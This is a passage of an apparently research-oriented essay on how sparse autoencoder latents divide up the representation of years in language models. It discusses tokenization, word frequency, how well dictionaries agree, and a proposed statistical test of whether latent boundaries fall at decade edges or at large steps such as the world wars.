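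The clearest departures from symmetry are at the years of the First and Second World Wars, where Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the word-embedding curve. They attribute these to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars. Tokenization cannot be the cause, because each year was a single word in this experiment. The kinks suggest that any jumps may come at dates such as 1914 and 1945, although a bend in the curve does not necessarily mean a long step. Jumps at those dates would fit the GPT-2 latents for the years after the Second World War.

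Events may matter this much because a date's position depends on many other words. When Karkada and colleagues erased all information about how often months appear together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more with some months than with others, and a handful of them was enough to restore the order. Names of people and events could help order years in the same way.

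### Breaks that depend on the question

A model can also create breaks when a question calls for categories. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared candidate shapes for several kinds of date and time. Each shape specifies a distance dᵢⱼ for every pair of values. On a circle, for example, late December is close to early January, while in a set of clusters all dates within a season are at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. The method looks for a projection W of the activations into three dimensions that reproduces those distances, then measures the remaining error on held-out examples:

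S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

Each prompt described three people and gave a date for each. When the prompt asked who came first, a circle was the best fit for the activations on its last token in nearly every model. When it asked who was born in a certain season, clusters were the best fit in every model, although the dates and the sentences before the question were of the same kind. Adding noise to the two or three dimensions the method had found lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy, while adding the same noise to a random set of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

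The activations for 20 March and 21 March may be close on one token and far apart on another. A dictionary trains on both kinds of token, so a boundary that looks arbitrary in a sweep over plain statements could follow a real break in the activations that appears only in answers to certain questions. Years could behave the same way if a prompt asks for a decade or a century.

The method can only partly determine the shape of the model's representation of years. Different shapes often scored so similarly that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to rank them. Engels and colleagues found that years form a circle, but Tiblias and colleagues describe that circle as a U, whose ends need not meet.

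### What tokens can explain

In the year sweep on Llama 3.1 8B, some latents peaked every ten years. This may be only because Llama 3 splits 1987 into "198" and "7", so the last token of each prompt is a single digit. But the tokenizer is not the only possible cause, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found a cycle with period ten among numbers that are single tokens, where the model does not receive the last digit separately. Testing sentences that continue after the year, such as "The date is 1987.", would help show whether the tokenizer is the cause. If the ten-year latents no longer fire on the full stop, they were probably responding to the digit token.

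A range such as the 1980s relates differently to the tokens, because all ten years share the token "198". At the "7" in 1987, the model has to retrieve the decade from "198", and it retrieves the same information for every year in the decade. If the activation is roughly the sum of a part for "198" and a part for "7", moving to the next year changes only the second part within a decade but both parts at a decade boundary. The activations would then jump at decade boundaries, as they do when each digit has its own circle.

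Tokenization does affect the measured activations. Gemma 2 splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar activations on the last token. The word embeddings treat each year as one word, so they provide a comparison in which years are not split.

Splitting years into digits probably doesn't explain by itself why Engels and colleagues found a year circle in GPT-2 but not in Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B both read digits one at a time, yet years in Gemma 2 2B still lie in order along a curve. Splitting digits does not seem to harm reasoning about dates much. On English questions, Bhatia and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.7% for Gemma 3 4B, which splits every digit, and 54.3% for GPT-4o. The way a tokenizer broke up dates mattered more in Hausa, which has far less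 training text.

Digit tokens could still explain why the *search* failed in Mistral. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by decoder direction. If the latents that fire on the last digit of a year mostly represent that digit, they may point in similar directions to other digit latents, and the algorithm would put them in a digit cluster. The model could then have an orderly curve of years that no cluster reveals. Running a year sweep on Mistral and plotting the activations directly would show whether that curve exists.

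GPT-2 has latents for ranges of single-token years, so ranges do not require token edges. Researchers could test whether Llama 3's boundaries depend on tokens by changing how numbers are split while keeping the model the same. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* reports that making Llama 3 8B Instruct group digits from the right, without retraining, raised its average accuracy on addition from 0.699 to 0.791. Under this rule, 1987 becomes "1" and "987", and the first token stays the same for the whole century. If a latent still had a boundary between 1989 and 1990, the change from "198" to "199" could not be the cause. It would be harder to interpret the boundary's disappearance, because the model rarely met years in this form during training.

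### What frequency can explain

In GPT-2's dictionaries, latents cover narrower ranges among recent years than among earlier ones. This is what one would expect if frequency sets the widths, and a rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. On a smooth curve, the extra loss from coarse tiling grows with about the square of a latent's width w. If years around some date appear with frequency p, a dictionary with a fixed number of latents for the curve minimizes

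Σ pw², subject to a fixed value of Σ 1/w

with both sums running over years. The solution is w ∝ p^(−1/3). A year that is eight times as common should therefore have latents half as wide. The calculation assumes fine, regular tiling, so the exact power may not hold for real dictionaries, but the direction of the effect should.

Recent ranges could also be narrow because the model spaces recent years further apart. If neighboring years are a distance v apart, the same calculation gives w ∝ (pv²)^(−1/3), so doubling the spacing narrows the latents by a factor of about 1.6 even if all years are equally common. A model may space recent years further apart because it has more to predict about them. *Date Fragments* (2025) traces how models such as Llama 3 assemble dates from pieces, and concludes that they learn dates from frequency and are biased toward contemporary years and standard Western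 formats. It is therefore hard to tell by observation whether the narrow ranges come from the frequency of years in the model's training text or in the dictionary's.

To find out why the ranges for recent years are narrow, researchers could keep the model fixed and train a second dictionary on text in which every year from 1900 to 1999 is equally common. If the recent ranges became wider, the cause would be how often each year appears in the dictionary's training text. If they stayed narrow, the cause would more likely be how the model spaces years.

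A smooth change in frequency affects widths, but it doesn't favor any particular year as a boundary. Frequency could favor one only where it changes abruptly, as it may at round numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) counted how often the numbers from 0 to 999 appear in web text and found that the counts have regular patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. How common a number is thus depends partly on its last digit, presumably because people often use round numbers.

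If round years are especially common, boundaries should tend to avoid them. On the ideal circle, the penalty on activity is lowest for a point along a latent's decoder direction and highest for a point halfway between two latents. Latents about ten years wide would therefore work best centered on 1980 and 1990, with the boundary near 1985. If boundaries followed decades instead, they would fall at 1980 and 1990. The round-year latents in GPT-2 also suggest that a dictionary can treat these years specially.

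Fu and colleagues also show how easy it is to mistake frequency for structure. They trained small language models on 10 billion tokens of text and looked for cycles in the vectors for numbers. They also measured how well a linear classifier could recover a number's last digit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training text or model | Cycles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Last-digit score |
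|---|---|---|
| transformer, original text | yes | 85.4 |
| transformer, at most one number in each passage | yes | 45.0 |
| transformer, numbers swapped between passages | yes | 28.8 |
| transformer, each number replaced at random according to overall frequency | yes | about 0 |
| LSTM (an older type of network), original text | yes, with a stronger ten-cycle | about 0 |

Random replacement preserves only the frequencies, which are enough to produce the cycles. But a linear classifier can no longer group the vectors by the numbers' last digits. A cycle with period ten in a plot of year activations is therefore weak evidence that the model groups years by last digit, and even weaker evidence about decades.

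### Agreement between dictionaries

If the boundaries reflect something in the model or the text, dictionaries trained on the same activations should have them in about the same places. Bhalla and colleagues compared Llama dictionaries and found strong agreement in how their activations encode positions on a given manifold, but only weak agreement between individual latents. The dictionaries' activations on random text showed no clear agreement.

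Two dictionaries can encode positions similarly without sharing boundaries. Suppose one has latents for 1950 to 1959, 1960 to 1969 and so on, while the other has latents for 1955 to 1964, 1965 to 1974 and so on, all with soft edges. No latent in one has a proper counterpart in the other. But in both, the full set of activations identifies the year, and years close in time have similar activations. Comparing the overall arrangement of years would therefore show strong agreement, even though the boundaries are five years apart. If latents were paired by their tuning curves, strong agreement would be some evidence of shared boundaries. Listing each dictionary's boundaries would be more direct than either comparison.

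*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proposes a comparison that would detect this difference. The comparison can split each latent's share of the total among several latents in the other dictionary, and it reports the fractions. In the example, the 1960s latent's share would divide about equally between the latents for 1955 to 1964 and 1965 to 1974. If the boundaries coincided, nearly all of it would go to one latent.

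Differences in design complicate the Llama comparison. Agreement on decoder directions was poorest for designs such as SpaDE, whose units mark points in activation space instead of directions. Comparing dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights is a cleaner test. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents in such dictionaries fall into two distinct groups, stable ones that reappear from run to run and unstable ones that rarely do. The unstable latents still fall within the same low-dimensional regions of activation space each time, as if each run used different axes for the same region.

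A tiling with arbitrary boundaries should behave like the unstable group, because each training run would divide the same curve of years at different points. If year latents were in the stable group, some feature of the activations or the text would have to determine their boundaries. The fifth explanation, that boundaries follow nothing stable, is the easiest to test because it requires only retraining a dictionary.

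Stability would not make a boundary meaningful, however, because dictionaries trained on the same model all reflect the accidental features of that model. When Fu and colleagues trained small models only to add single-token numbers, their representations of numbers varied with the random seed and the training method. A boundary could therefore follow one model's representation faithfully and still be absent from a second model trained on the same data.

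### A boundary test

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dictionary has eleven range-tuned latents that cover the years 1900 to 1999, with ten boundaries between them. Latents for the last digit have to be left out, or the strongest latent would change every year. There are 99 gaps between neighboring years, and nine of them are decade edges. If the ten boundaries fell in random gaps, an average of 10 × 9/99, or about 0.9, would fall at decade edges.

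| Boundaries at decade edges | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.046 |
| 4 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.0004 |

These probabilities overstate the evidence that five hits would give for decades, because they assume that each boundary falls independently of the others. If the latents in a tiling are all about ten years wide, their boundaries are about ten years apart, so either nearly all of them hit a decade edge or nearly all of them miss. With perfectly regular ten-year spacing, the chance that every boundary hits a decade edge is 1 in 10. A fairer comparison would slide the whole set of boundaries along the century one year at a time and count how often the shifted set hits at least as many decade edges as the real one.

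Sliding a single regular tiling cannot produce strong evidence, whatever its boundaries follow, but repeating the experiment with new starting weights can. If the position of a regular tiling were random, three separately trained dictionaries would all line up with the decades about one time in 1,000.

Even a convincing match with decades would not show that the boundaries follow the model, and a failure to match would not show that they don't. The model's largest jumps could be at 1914 and 1945. The test therefore also needs the length of every step between neighboring years:

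s(y) = ‖m(y + 1) − m(y)‖

where m(y) is the average activation for year y over many different sentences. Ten random boundaries would coincide with about one of the ten longest steps, and with five or more of them with a probability of about 0.0007, subject to the same warning about regular spacing. The two results together narrow down the explanation.

| At decade edges? | At the longest steps? | Likely explanation |
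|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model separates decades, perhaps because of its tokens |
| no | yes | the model has breaks at other dates, such as wars |
| yes | no | an effect of the dictionary's training text, or coincidence |
| no | no | frequency, or nothing stable |

Steps between decades are safer to measure on a word or full stop after the year, which is the same in every sentence, than on the year's last token. In Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, that token changes from "9" to "0" at every decade edge and nowhere else, so any peculiarity in how the model represents those two digits would look like a break between decades. Subtracting the average activation for each last digit would make this problem worse. If the years were evenly spaced along a line, the subtraction would remove each year's position within its decade and leave a staircase with a jump at every decade edge.

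GPT-2's single-token years, from 1930 to 2020, avoid the problem. There are 90 gaps between consecutive years, and nine are again decade edges, so the odds are nearly the same as in the illustration. GPT-2's public dictionaries also come in several sizes. If the boundaries stayed in place as the latents became narrower, that would be good evidence that they follow the activations.

Much of the material for a test on Llama 3.1 8B also exists. Bhalla and colleagues have tuning curves from several dictionaries for 199 years. Bhatia and colleagues, whose models include Llama 3.1 8B, take the difference between the average activations of each year and the next, then average these differences to find an overall direction of time. The boundary test needs the length of each difference before averaging. But their years run only from 1990 to 2024, which gives 34 gaps and three decade edges, one of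 which is also the turn of the millennium. A useful test would need the same measurement over at least a century.
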